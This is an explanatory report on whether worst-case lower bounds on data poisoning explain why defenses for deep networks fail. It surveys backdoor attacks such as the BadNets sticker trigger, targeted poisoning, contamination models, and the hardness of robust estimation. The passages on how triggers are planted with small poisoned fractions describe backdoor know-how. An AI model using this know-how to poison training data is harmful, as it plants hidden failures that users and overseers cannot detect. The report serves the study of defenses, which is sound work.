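# Do worst-case lower bounds on data poisoning explain why defenses for deep networks fail?

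## What is data poisoning, and what is a worst-case lower bound?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to 2006, when an attack misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Neural networks have enlarged the problem because their developers collect data from the web faster than anyone can check it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outsider can place corrupted files online and wait for a data-harvesting program to collect them.

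Theorists have proved lower bounds, which show that poisoned data forces some amount of error on any learner, or on any fast one. Later attacks have defeated many of the defenses that practitioners built. Whether the lower bounds explain these failures depends on what theorists have proved and on whether the attacker in the proofs resembles the attacker in the experiments.

Suppose an attacker takes some of the training images for a road-sign classifier, pastes a small yellow square onto each and relabels them all "speed limit". A network trained on this dataset classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it labels any sign with a yellow square a speed limit. The square is the trigger, and the planted behavior is a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tried a version of this on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, marking stop signs with a square about the size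 of a Post-it note. Their network labeled 90.3 percent of marked stop signs as speed limits. This is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0 to 89.3 percent, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labeled it a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

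### What the attacker wants

Instead of planting a backdoor, an attacker may have the cruder goal of lowering the model's overall accuracy. With road signs, the attacker could scatter wrong labels across the dataset until the network is useless. The 2008 attack on spam filters worked roughly this way. The attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to reject legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues note that plain label-flipping may require changing a large share of the data, and that defenders usually notice the damage because it shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures.

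A targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen input, such as one photograph of a particular stop sign, and leaves other predictions unchanged. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack that changes a speech recognition system's output when one particular person speaks one particular digit. The attack uses no trigger, and the attacker need not modify the input after training.

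A backdoor is broader than a targeted attack because it works on any input that carries the trigger, but the attacker has to tamper with the training data and later give the trained model an input containing the trigger. Neither attack has to change overall accuracy noticeably, and much of the classical theory measures overall accuracy.

### Who sees and controls what

In this report, the defender is the party that holds the training data and trains the model. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, describes a typical case. The defender sees every example and chooses the architecture and training method, but does not know whether any examples are poisoned, how many, what the trigger looks like, or which class the attacker has targeted. The attacker contributes data but does not control the training. *SCR* also assumes that the defender has a small set of labeled examples known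 to be clean, which the standard theoretical models do not assume.

The original road-sign experiment, in *BadNets*, had a different setting. The user either outsources training to another company or downloads a finished network, and the attacker is whoever did the training. This attacker can change the learning rate or set the network's weights by hand, and the user can do little except test the result. A user who receives only a finished model has no training set to search for poison, so the defenses and many of the proofs about data poisoning do not apply.

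The yellow-square trick does not need that much power, though. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker has no knowledge of the model or access to the existing training data, and can only add images. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition dataset of roughly 600,000 was enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent.

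Papers on data poisoning make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the parameter values at every step of training. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) writes web pages in the hope that some of them reach a model's training set, but cannot control which ones do. Proofs of safety usually assume something close to the first attacker, because a guarantee against someone who knows everything also covers someone who knows less. A proof that defense is impossible against the first attacker doesn't automatically extend to a weaker one, who may be unable to do the same damage.

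Defenses that act on the training data fall into two families. In filtering, the defender tries to find and remove the poisoned examples before the final training run. In partition aggregation, the defender trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes their majority vote, so one poisoned example can corrupt at most one vote.

### How the attacker may change the data

The central quantity is the corrupted fraction, η, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. In the face-recognition experiment, η was about 0.008 percent. A contamination model defines what the attacker may do with that share.

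In the mildest common model, the attacker can only add points. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) describes it as a mixture in which a fraction 1 − η of the sample comes from the true distribution and a fraction η comes from a distribution the attacker chooses. Someone who uploads doctored photographs to a site that a developer scrapes roughly fits this model.

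In the harsher model, which this report calls bounded contamination, the attacker sees the whole clean sample and then replaces up to a fraction η of it with anything. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced this model to learning theory as nasty noise, except that there the number of replaced examples is random and only averages a fraction η of the sample. An insider with write access to the dataset has this power and, unlike the uploader, can delete clean examples. If the clean data contains a few correctly labeled stop signs with yellow stickers, which would teach a network to ignore the stickers, the insider can remove them.

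Malicious noise is an older model that lies between these two. The attacker controls each example independently with probability η, and can rewrite those examples freely but cannot choose which ones they are.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that, for any given type of corruption, an attacker who sees the sample is no stronger than one who does not, provided the learner can collect a polynomially larger sample and train on a random part of it. A defender whose dataset is fixed may not be able to meet this condition. Letting the attacker choose which examples to corrupt also adds fairly little difficulty if the learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs. In that setting, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert a fast learner that withstands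 malicious noise into one that withstands nasty noise, with roughly η extra error. The gap between the two kinds of noise can be far larger for a single known distribution.

### What a worst-case lower bound asserts

In learning theory, the concept is the true labeling rule, and the concept class is the set of rules the learner must be prepared for. A robustness guarantee keeps a learner's error below some value for every distribution of inputs, every concept in the class and every attack on a fraction η of the training data. A worst-case lower bound shows that, for every learner, some combination of distribution, concept and attack pushes the error above a stated value, so no learner can guarantee an error below it. The bound does not show that this happens for every distribution or every concept.

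To illustrate the difference, suppose the sign classifier's inputs come in just two forms, A and B, each repeated many times. Everyone knows the right label for A. The label for B is either "stop" or "speed limit", and the learner has to find out which. The attacker controls η = 5 percent of the data.

Let B make up 10 percent of the examples. The attacker relabels half of the Bs, which uses up the 5 percent exactly. If the truth is "stop", the learner sees Bs labeled half "stop" and half "speed limit". If the truth is "speed limit", it sees the same thing. No amount of data or cleverness can tell the two situations apart. A learner that commits to one label is wrong on all the Bs in one of the two situations, which is an error of 10 percent, or 2η. (One that flips a coin for each B does better, at 5 percent on average.)

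If B instead makes up 20 percent of the examples, and the concept class, the learner, the attacker's budget and everything else stay the same, the attacker can relabel only a quarter of the Bs. A learner that takes the majority label for B gets it right, so its error is zero apart from sampling luck. The theorem that some distribution forces an error of 2η is still true, but the distribution in this example does not.

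The 10 percent version is essentially how Bshouty and colleagues prove that no learner with a deterministic output can guarantee error below 2η. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, objects that the proof relies on a "heavy" point, a single input that recurs throughout the dataset, and that in practice a learner could often memorize the label of such a point. Photographs rarely repeat like that. Blanc shows that without heavy points, the best possible guarantee is 3η/2 for learners that must handle every distribution and η for learners that know the distribution of inputs, so even the constant in the bound depends on which distributions the worst case includes.

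A successful attack does not imply a lower bound either. Kamath's simplest example is estimating the mean of a bell-shaped population from n measurements. An attacker who changes a single measurement, so that η = 1/n, can move the sample mean as far as he likes. This is a weakness of the sample mean rather than a limit on learning, because the median of the same data hardly moves. If the population has variance 1 and η is below a third, the median's error stays within a constant multiple of 1/√n + η.

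The yellow square experiment likewise shows that a network trained in the ordinary way picks up the backdoor. It does not test whether some other learner could have resisted the same poisoned images. Breaking a hundred defenses would not settle that question either, because a lower bound has to cover every learner, including those nobody has tried.

The lower bounds and the attack experiments may not measure the same thing. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the paper that set the pattern for these bounds, Kearns and Li count a learner's mistakes on the distribution that produced the clean examples. Stop signs with yellow squares hardly ever occur in that distribution, so a network could misread every one of them and still have almost no overall error. For the face-recognition experiment's η, the 2η formula gives an overall error of less than 0.02 percent, while the attack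 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on inputs with the trigger. A bound on overall error neither predicts that success rate nor rules it out.

### Any learner, or any fast learner

The toy case with 10 percent Bs is an information-theoretic lower bound. The two situations produce identical data, so unlimited computing time would not help. Kearns and Li call such limits "absolute", and their main one says that a learner that must guarantee 90 percent accuracy can tolerate corruption in at most about 10 percent of its examples. Learners with unlimited time can get close to this limit. Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out that a brute-force search for the concept that agrees with the most training examples gets the error down to a constant multiple of η.

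That search may take too long to be practical, so computational lower bounds consider only fast learners, usually those whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Proving such a bound requires either restricting attention to a particular class of algorithms or assuming that some other problem is hard. Blanc, Huang and colleagues assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and underlie much of cryptography. They then build concept classes that a fast learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast learner can learn to even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at a small fraction of that rate. Brute force would still succeed, because the poisoned data contains enough information to recover the concept.

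A slow algorithm is not by itself evidence of such a limit. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a general-purpose way to make fast learners tolerate malicious noise. The method tolerates a noise rate of only about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the learner would need on clean data, but this does not establish a limit for other methods. In estimating an average in many dimensions, for example, the Tukey median, a generalization of the ordinary median, achieves the best possible dependence on η but is NP-hard to compute. For decades, every fast alternative had an error that grew with the number of dimensions. In 2016, Kamath recounts, he and his collaborators found a different estimator that runs in polynomial time and comes within a factor of about √log(1/η) of the Tukey median's error from contamination.

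## How much error can poisoned data force on any learner?

For a learner with unlimited computing time, the average error that poisoning can force is a small multiple of η. The multiple depends on what the attacker can do to the data and on whether the learner may answer at random. An attacker who knows the test input in advance can force more error, and the maximum then also depends on how complex the concept class is.

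### Limits on average error

Kearns and Li proved the limit for malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the attacker can rewrite. A learner can keep its error below a value e only if the attacker's rate η is less than e/(1 + e), so an attacker with rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η), or about 5.3 percent when η is 5 percent. This holds for nearly every concept class and any amount of data, provided the learner gives each input one fixed label.

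The proof works like the earlier example with the B signs, where the attacker makes two possible truths look the same. Let p be the Bs' share of the clean distribution. Honest Bs then make up (1 − η)p of the training data. The attacker spends the whole of η on Bs with the opposite label. The two labels balance when η = (1 − η)p, so p = η/(1 − η), and a learner that commits to one label gets every B wrong in one of the two cases. (Kearns and Li draw positive and negative examples from separate sources, so their version needs four inputs, but the arithmetic is the same.)

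Under bounded contamination, the limit rises to 2η, as in the earlier example, because each replacement can remove a correctly labeled B and add a wrongly labeled one. Bshouty and colleagues prove this limit for every non-trivial class, meaning any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another.

Brute-force search for the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves error arbitrarily close to 2η. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the poisoned data, so the chosen rule does too. In the worst case, all of those disagreements fall on clean examples. The chosen rule may also be wrong on every clean example the attacker removed, which adds another η.

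Random labeling mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li cite Angluin and Laird's result that, for some classes, fast algorithms can learn accurately when random errors flip any share of the labels below one half. If 5 percent of all labels flip at random, about 95 percent of the Bs still have the right label. The attacker does damage by concentrating the same number of wrong labels on one kind of input.

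### Learners that flip coins

Suppose the learner independently labels each B "stop" with probability q. The Bs make up 2η of the clean distribution. If the truth is "stop", the learner's error is 2η(1 − q), and if the truth is "speed limit", it is 2ηq. The two errors add up to 2η for any q, so the larger one is at least η. The fair coin from the earlier example has q = 1/2, which makes both errors exactly η.

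For more than two decades after Bshouty and colleagues introduced the model, nobody knew whether randomized learners could do this well in general. Blanc showed in 2026 that the limits given earlier for data without heavy points apply to randomized learners on any data. These limits are η for learners that know the distribution of clean inputs and 3η/2 for those that do not. A trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs can replace knowledge of the distribution. A randomized learner can also get within any ε of η if the attacker can change only labels.

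The extra η/2 comes from inputs that the attacker hides. Let η be 5 percent again, and suppose there are thousands of types of road sign. Types C and D each make up 5 percent of real traffic signs and all the others are rare, but the learner has no information about which types are common. The attacker replaces nearly all the Ds with mislabeled Cs, so that the labels on C are evenly split, and gives the few remaining Ds the wrong label. The learner can guess at random on C, which produces an error of 2.5 percent. But D now looks like any of the thousands of rare types, with a consistent but false label, so the learner gets it wrong every time. This adds another 5 percent, for a total error of 7.5 percent. A learner given D's real frequency would detect that D had almost vanished from the data.

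Blanc's method for reaching η uses this kind of knowledge. For each candidate rule, the learner estimates how much of the data the attacker must have changed if that rule were the true one. It then looks for a randomized classifier whose error against every candidate is no larger than that candidate's estimate. The attacker changed only a fraction η of the data, so the classifier's error against the true rule is at most about η. With the Bs, either label would have required changing 5 percent of the data, and a coin flip has an error of at most 5 percent whichever label is right. Blanc's search is slow, but Klivans and colleagues have since found fast algorithms that reach the same error for some classes.

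Blanc also found the best randomized guarantee for malicious noise, which is half of Kearns and Li's limit. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had reached six sevenths of that limit in 1999 with a dataset of practical size. The table gives the best guarantees, omitting ε, and their values when η is 0.5 percent.

| What the attacker can do | One fixed label per input | Randomized labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite examples picked by chance (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η), or 0.50% | half of η/(1 − η), or 0.25% |
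| Replace chosen examples, learner does not know the input distribution | 2η, or 1% | 3η/2, or 0.75% |
| Replace chosen examples, learner knows the input distribution | 2η, or 1% | η, or 0.5% |
| Change only the labels of chosen examples | 2η, or 1% | η, or 0.5% |

The size of these numbers matters more to someone defending a network than the differences between them. An attacker who controls 0.5% of the data can force at most about 1% average error on a learner with unlimited time.

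### Attacks on one chosen input

These limits assume an attacker who must choose the poisoned data without knowing the test inputs. A targeted attacker knows the test input in advance and can use the whole poisoning budget on it.

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) found that learning can still succeed under this attack if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. One of their learners trains on a small random part of the data. If the attacker has changed 100 examples out of a million and the learner draws 100 at random, the chance of drawing any poisoned example is at most 1 percent, as long as the attacker can't predict the draw. With a larger dataset and the same 100 poisoned examples, the learner can draw more examples and still be less likely to draw a poisoned one.

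This stops working when the attacker controls a constant fraction of the data, because a larger sample then contains more poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues proved that such an attacker can sometimes push the error toward 100 percent. The attack does not always need a contrived distribution. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions, changing a fraction of the data on the order of 1/√k is enough to defeat any learner that must output a linear rule. With 10,000 features, that is around 1 percent, ignoring constants.

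Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the concept class. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible way of labeling them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can label three points that are not all in a row in all eight ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules on k features have VC dimension k + 1.

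The lower bound uses d shattered inputs, one very common and the others each making up η/2 of the distribution. In a training set of n examples, a rare input appears about ηn/2 times, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy of it. The labels of the other inputs don't help the learner recover the correct label. An attacker without a target could do this to only a couple of the rare inputs at once. A targeted attacker sees which input will be tested before using the budget, so all d − 1 rare inputs are vulnerable.

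The quantity dη therefore measures the share of test inputs for which the attacker could have prepared a successful attack. Each input may need a different poisoned training set, so dη is not the error rate of any single poisoned model.

The constants in the theorem's lower and upper bounds are far apart. Hanneke and colleagues prove that any learner has an error of at least dη/32 or 1 percent, whichever is smaller, on some distribution, and that some learner's error never exceeds 42dη. For linear rules on ten features and η = 0.01 percent, these bounds are 0.003 percent and 4.6 percent. With a thousand features, they are 0.3 percent and 420 percent, so the upper bound guarantees nothing.

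All of this assumes that some rule in the class is perfect. In real data, labels are often ambiguous, and targeted attacks can then do more damage. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 labels for a single input, each decided by a fair coin, and predicts the majority. No learner can expect better than 50 percent accuracy on this input. But the count for either label is rarely more than 100 away from 5,000, so a targeted attacker who changes 101 labels, about 1 percent, can make the wrong label the majority about 98 percent of the time.

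A randomized learner can soften this by gradually raising its probability of answering "stop" as the share of "stop" labels grows, so that a small change in the data changes that probability only slightly. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the best achievable excess error is then about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. A gentler slope would resist poison better but cause too many errors on clean data. When η is small, √(dη) is much larger than dη. For d = 10 and η = 0.01 percent, dη is 0.1 percent and √(dη) is about 3 percent. More data doesn't remove the problem, since for every learner some fixed distribution lets the attacker force an error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

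### What this means for large networks

A network that can fit its n training images under any labeling shatters them, so its VC dimension is at least n. Large networks can often do this, and the targeted bounds then provide little information about them.

If an attacker changes a single example, η = 1/n. When d is at least n, the upper bound of 42dη is then at least 4,200 percent. It already passes 100 percent once d exceeds n/42, which is about 1,200 for a dataset of 50,000 images. The lower bound never exceeds 1 percent, however large d is. So for a network with d at least n, the theorem establishes that on some distribution, changing one example is enough to make any learner fail on at least 1 percent of targeted inputs. It does not determine where between 1 and 100 percent the worst-case failure rate lies.

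The distribution in that proof is also unlike a set of photographs. Its labels are independent coin flips, so the learner can learn about an input only from copies of it. A road-sign network learns about one stop sign from thousands of others, and an attacker has to overcome all of that evidence. VC dimension depends on which labelings a network could represent, not on which of them training tends to find. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) instead ties the tolerable amount of poison to how many clean examples a particular task needs.

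Gao and colleagues found that neural networks are vulnerable in practice. They ran targeted attacks on nearest-neighbor classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and the methods with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be easier to attack. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways to discourage a network from memorizing its data, did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model flexible enough to fit its data closely is easier to mislead at a single point. These results fit the idea that complexity makes targeted attacks easier, but they don't test the dη formula.

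### Why average error misses backdoors

Triggered inputs are so rare in clean data that a backdoor hardly affects average error. Suppose one clean road sign in 100,000 has a yellow square on it. A network that misreads every such sign adds 0.001 percentage points to its average error, far below the 1 percent that the theory allows when η is 0.5 percent. In general, if triggered inputs make up a fraction t of the clean distribution, failing on all of them adds at most t to the error, so a guarantee of at most 1 percent error restricts the backdoor only if t is above 1 percent.

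The attacker in the classical theory is strong enough to plant a backdoor. Kearns and Li allow it to fill the training data with inputs that never occur in the clean distribution. But they remark that a learner can effectively ignore very rare examples, because only errors on the clean distribution count. That is reasonable if test inputs are drawn at random, but an attacker with a backdoor chooses the test inputs and can, for example, put a sticker that triggers the backdoor on any road sign.

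The targeted bounds concern individual inputs, but they don't cover backdoors either. Gao and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues both treat a backdoor as poisoning combined with a second attack at test time. Their models include only the poisoning, so the attacker can't alter the test input, which comes from the clean distribution. Their attacker's job is easier in another way, because it can prepare a new poisoned dataset for each target, while a backdoor has to work on many inputs after a single round of poisoning.

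One could apply the argument about the Bs to triggered inputs alone, because clean examples with a yellow square are so rare that an attacker's poisoned examples, at 0.5 percent of the data, would easily outnumber them. But the argument works only if the concept class allows the correct label for a stop sign with a yellow square to be "speed limit". If the learner can rule that out in advance, no function in the class fits the poisoned labels, and the proof fails.

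## What can robust learners achieve in principle but not in reasonable time?

The limits on average error given so far hold even for learners with unlimited computing time. To find out how much accuracy a learner must give up to run in reasonable time, theorists have mostly studied robust mean estimation, a simpler task than classification. The learner receives points in d dimensions, a fraction η of them poisoned, and has to estimate the mean of the distribution that produced the clean points. The task is relevant to networks because a network turns each input into a vector, its learned representation, and many filters search these vectors for poison using tools from robust mean estimation.

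### Estimating a mean from poisoned data

Suppose the clean points come from a Gaussian distribution in d = 10,000 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. A typical clean point lies about √d = 100 from the mean. An attacker who controls a fraction η = 0.03 of the data can put all of the poisoned points 100 away from the mean in the same direction. None of them is unusually far from the mean, but together they move the sample mean by η√d = 3.

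Taking the median of each coordinate does not solve this. Each median is off by order η, and over d = 10,000 coordinates these errors can again add up to a distance of order η√d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, conclude that the central difficulty is that a learner cannot identify outliers one at a time in high dimensions, even when together they move the mean a lot.

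The fast estimators of 2016 removed the factor √d. The remaining error depends on the assumptions about the clean data. If the only assumption is that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the best possible error is of order σ√η. To see why, suppose a fraction η of the clean points lie σ/√η away from the rest, all on one side. They add about η × σ²/η = σ² to the variance, which the assumption allows, and they move the mean by η × σ/√η = σ√η. An attacker can replace all of these points, and the learner then cannot detect that they existed. At η = 3 percent, the resulting error is 0.17σ. Fast algorithms achieve the same rate, so requiring a fast algorithm increases the error by at most a constant factor.

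An attacker can hide less in Gaussian data because few points lie far from the mean. But two Gaussians whose means are about η apart overlap so much that the right poison can make their datasets look the same, which forces an error of order η. A slow algorithm achieves this order by combining medians along a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. The known fast algorithms have an error of order η√log(1/η).

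The table compares the rates when the standard deviation is at most 1 and gives values for η = 3 percent. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers show only roughly how large the gaps are.

| What the learner may assume about clean data | Unlimited time | Known fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η, or 0.17 | √η, or 0.17 |
| Bounded fourth moments as well | η^(3/4), or 0.07 | √η, or 0.17 (as of 2019) |
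| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, covariance known | η√log(1/η), or 0.056 | η√log(1/η), or 0.056 |
| Exactly Gaussian, covariance known | η, or 0.03 | η√log(1/η), or 0.056 |

For Gaussian data, a fast learner's error is about 1.9 times that of a learner with unlimited time. A defender would often be unable to notice this difference. With 5,000 examples of one class and 512-dimensional representations, ordinary sampling error is about √(d/n) = 0.32 even without poisoning. Reducing it to 0.03 would take roughly 570,000 examples.

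### A distribution hidden in one direction

Someone may find a fast algorithm that closes the Gaussian gap, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) showed in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that it cannot be a statistical query (SQ) algorithm. An SQ algorithm chooses a function and receives the function's average over the data distribution, correct to within some tolerance. It has no access to individual examples. Most standard techniques can work this way, including spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search.

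The attack is easiest to picture in one dimension. The top 3 percent of a standard Gaussian lies more than 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. An attacker who deletes those points moves the sample mean by 0.07 but the median by only 0.04. A learner with one-dimensional data can use the median, or detect the missing right tail with a histogram. In many dimensions, the learner must first find the direction along which to plot the histogram.

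The proof has four steps.

1. Start with a one-dimensional Gaussian whose mean is slightly above zero. The attacker deletes some points and adds others until the first m moments (the mean, the variance, the skew and so on) exactly match those of a Gaussian centered at zero.
2. Pick a random direction v in d dimensions. Let the data follow this poisoned distribution along v and an ordinary Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The true mean lies a short way along v, so a learner that estimates it accurately has found v.
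3. Suppose the learner examines some other direction u. It sees a blurred copy of the poisoned distribution, which differs from a Gaussian by about t^(m+1), where t is the cosine of the angle between u and v. In 1,000 dimensions, t is typically around 0.03, so with three matched moments the difference is about one in a million.
4. The space contains exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, and v could be any of them. The learner must either make exponentially many queries or make queries so precise that answering them from real data takes a huge sample.

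The number of moments the attacker can match grows as η shrinks, at least as fast as the fourth root of log(1/η). An SQ algorithm that achieves an error of order η must therefore run for time at least d raised to a power of that order. More generally, no polynomial-time SQ algorithm can reduce the factor √log(1/η) to any smaller power of log(1/η).

This gap is often called super-polynomial, but it is super-polynomial only when η shrinks toward zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves error of order η in time d^O(√log(1/η)), which is polynomial in d for any fixed η. At η = 3 percent, the fourth root of log(1/η) is 1.4 and the square root is 1.9. The unknown constants multiplying these values matter more than the values themselves, so the theorem is little help in estimating how long the computation would take when 3 percent of the data is poisoned.

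The attacker also has to be able to delete clean points. If it can only add points, a fast algorithm achieves error of order η and the gap disappears. An insider with write access to the dataset can therefore exploit this limit on fast learners, but someone who can only upload doctored photographs cannot.

### When speed costs data

For some problems, a fast learner needs much more data than a slow one to reach the same accuracy. Suppose a learner is estimating a mean with d coordinates and knows that only k of them are nonzero. On clean data, a fast algorithm needs only about k log d examples. On poisoned data, a slow algorithm still needs only about k log d, but the known fast algorithms need about k² log d. For k = 100 and d = 1 million, that is around 1,400 examples for the slow algorithm and 140,000 for the fast ones, ignoring constants.

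Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SQ algorithms cannot, in general, do much better than k² examples. The attacker puts its points on the opposite side of zero from the true mean, so the whole dataset has mean zero. This matches only one moment, which is enough because a sparse direction is so hard to find. The attack deletes nothing, so the uploader can carry it out too. The theorem is asymptotic, with η shrinking slowly as k grows, so the figures for k = 100 describe known algorithms rather than a proved limit. Estimating a covariance matrix to within a constant factor has a similar gap. About d examples suffice in principle, but fast SQ algorithms need nearly d².

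This kind of gap hurts a defender more than a small loss of accuracy does. Someone training a network can rent more computers but may be unable to get a hundred times as many examples. If the extra examples come from the same websites, the attacker may control the same share of them.

A limit on running time can also stop a learner from benefiting from more data. In linear regression with clean Gaussian inputs and an attacker who corrupts a fraction η of the responses, a learner with unlimited time can bring its error toward zero as the dataset grows, even with η fixed. This slow estimator searches every direction for inputs far from the center, where corrupted responses do less harm to the estimated slope. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fast SQ algorithm cannot get below an error of order η times the noise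 level. The slow estimator's advantage grows very slowly with the number of examples. Ignoring constants, with 100 features and η = 3 percent, it is a factor of 1.6 at a million examples and reaches 3 only at about 900 million.

### Bounds that rest on other hard problems

SQ bounds count queries and ignore the time an algorithm spends processing the answers. They therefore can't show that the problem in the second row of the earlier table, where the clean data has bounded fourth moments, is hard. A polynomial number of queries is enough to achieve the best error in that case, but the known ways of turning the answers into an estimate take exponential time. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, instead used a reduction, which shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another that researchers believe to be hard.

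Their hard problem is to tell two kinds of graph apart. In one kind, some small set of vertices has nearly all of its edges inside the set. In the other, nearly all the edges of every set of that size lead outside it. *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) formulates the small-set expansion hypothesis as the claim that this problem is NP-hard. If the hypothesis is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem.

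Hopkins and Li turn each vertex of a graph into a vector. A small set of vertices whose edges stay mostly within the set becomes a small group of vectors that shift the mean in the same direction. If no such set exists, no small group of vectors can shift the mean much, a property called resilience. An algorithm that could certify resilience could therefore also determine whether the graph has such a set.

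Hopkins and Li show that, under the standard hypothesis, no fast algorithm can certify resilience or bounded moments in general. The methods known in 2019 relied on such certificates, but this result does not rule out a fast estimator that works without one. To rule out every fast estimator with an error clearly better than √η on resilient data, they assume a stronger, nonstandard version of the hypothesis. Both results apply even if the attacker can only add points.

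The planted clique problem is another source of hardness. A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. In a random graph with a million vertices, where each pair is connected with probability one half, the largest clique will have fewer than 40 members. Connecting 100 randomly chosen vertices to one another creates a clique far larger than any that would arise by chance, but no known polynomial-time algorithm detects planted cliques whose size grows as the cube root of the number of vertices. According to the planted clique conjecture, no such algorithm exists for cliques somewhat smaller than the square root of the number of vertices.

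*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that only has to decide whether the mean of a Gaussian is zero or at least α away from zero. If the attacker must choose the poison before seeing the clean sample and the dimension d is very large, a slow learner needs about dη³/α⁴ examples, where η is the poisoned fraction. Brennan and Bresler's reduction from planted clique suggests that a fast learner needs about dη²/α⁴, which is 33 times as many when η is 3 percent. Canonne and colleagues prove the same limit for algorithms that decide using a low-degree polynomial of the data.

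They also consider whether keeping the training data secret helps a defender. On this problem, it helps a slow learner, which needs about dη²/α⁴ examples only if the attacker sees the clean sample. A fast learner needs about that many either way, so secrecy barely helps it.

### Which assumptions still stand

AI systems refuted several hardness assumptions in autumn 2026. The best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. New algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve it in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, slightly less than exponential. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes the hypothesis in its title. It also lists the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses as refuted, both of which concern problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms.

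Any bound on poisoning that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis has lost its support, but many can be recovered in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) shows that an older hypothesis, from 1990, is consistent with the new algorithms and supports many of the same conclusions with slightly smaller exponents. For instance, a lower bound of 2^n on running time might become 2^(n^0.99), which is still infeasible for large n.

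None of the bounds on mean estimation, regression or testing described here used the refuted hypotheses. Planted clique looks unaffected. Simple search already solves it in about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than the new 3-SAT algorithms take, and it is still unknown whether polynomial time is enough. In November 2026, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues still based an encryption scheme partly on the conjecture in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, citing decades of failed attempts to solve the problem and proofs that several restricted classes of algorithms cannot solve it.

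The small-set expansion hypothesis is closely tied to the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). But *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani, 2010) showed that the small-set expansion hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger version of the conjecture, restricted to inputs with an extra expansion property. The new proof therefore establishes a consequence of the hypothesis but leaves the hypothesis open. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a November paper on spanning trees, still uses it as an assumption.

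| Bound | Algorithms it covers | Unproved assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and sparse means (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | SQ algorithms | None | Proved |
| Certifying resilience or moments (Hopkins and Li) | All fast algorithms that certify | Small-set expansion, P ≠ NP | Open |
| Estimating resilient means (Hopkins and Li) | All fast algorithms | Nonstandard small-set expansion | Open |
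| Testing a mean (Brennan and Bresler) | All fast algorithms | Planted clique | Open |
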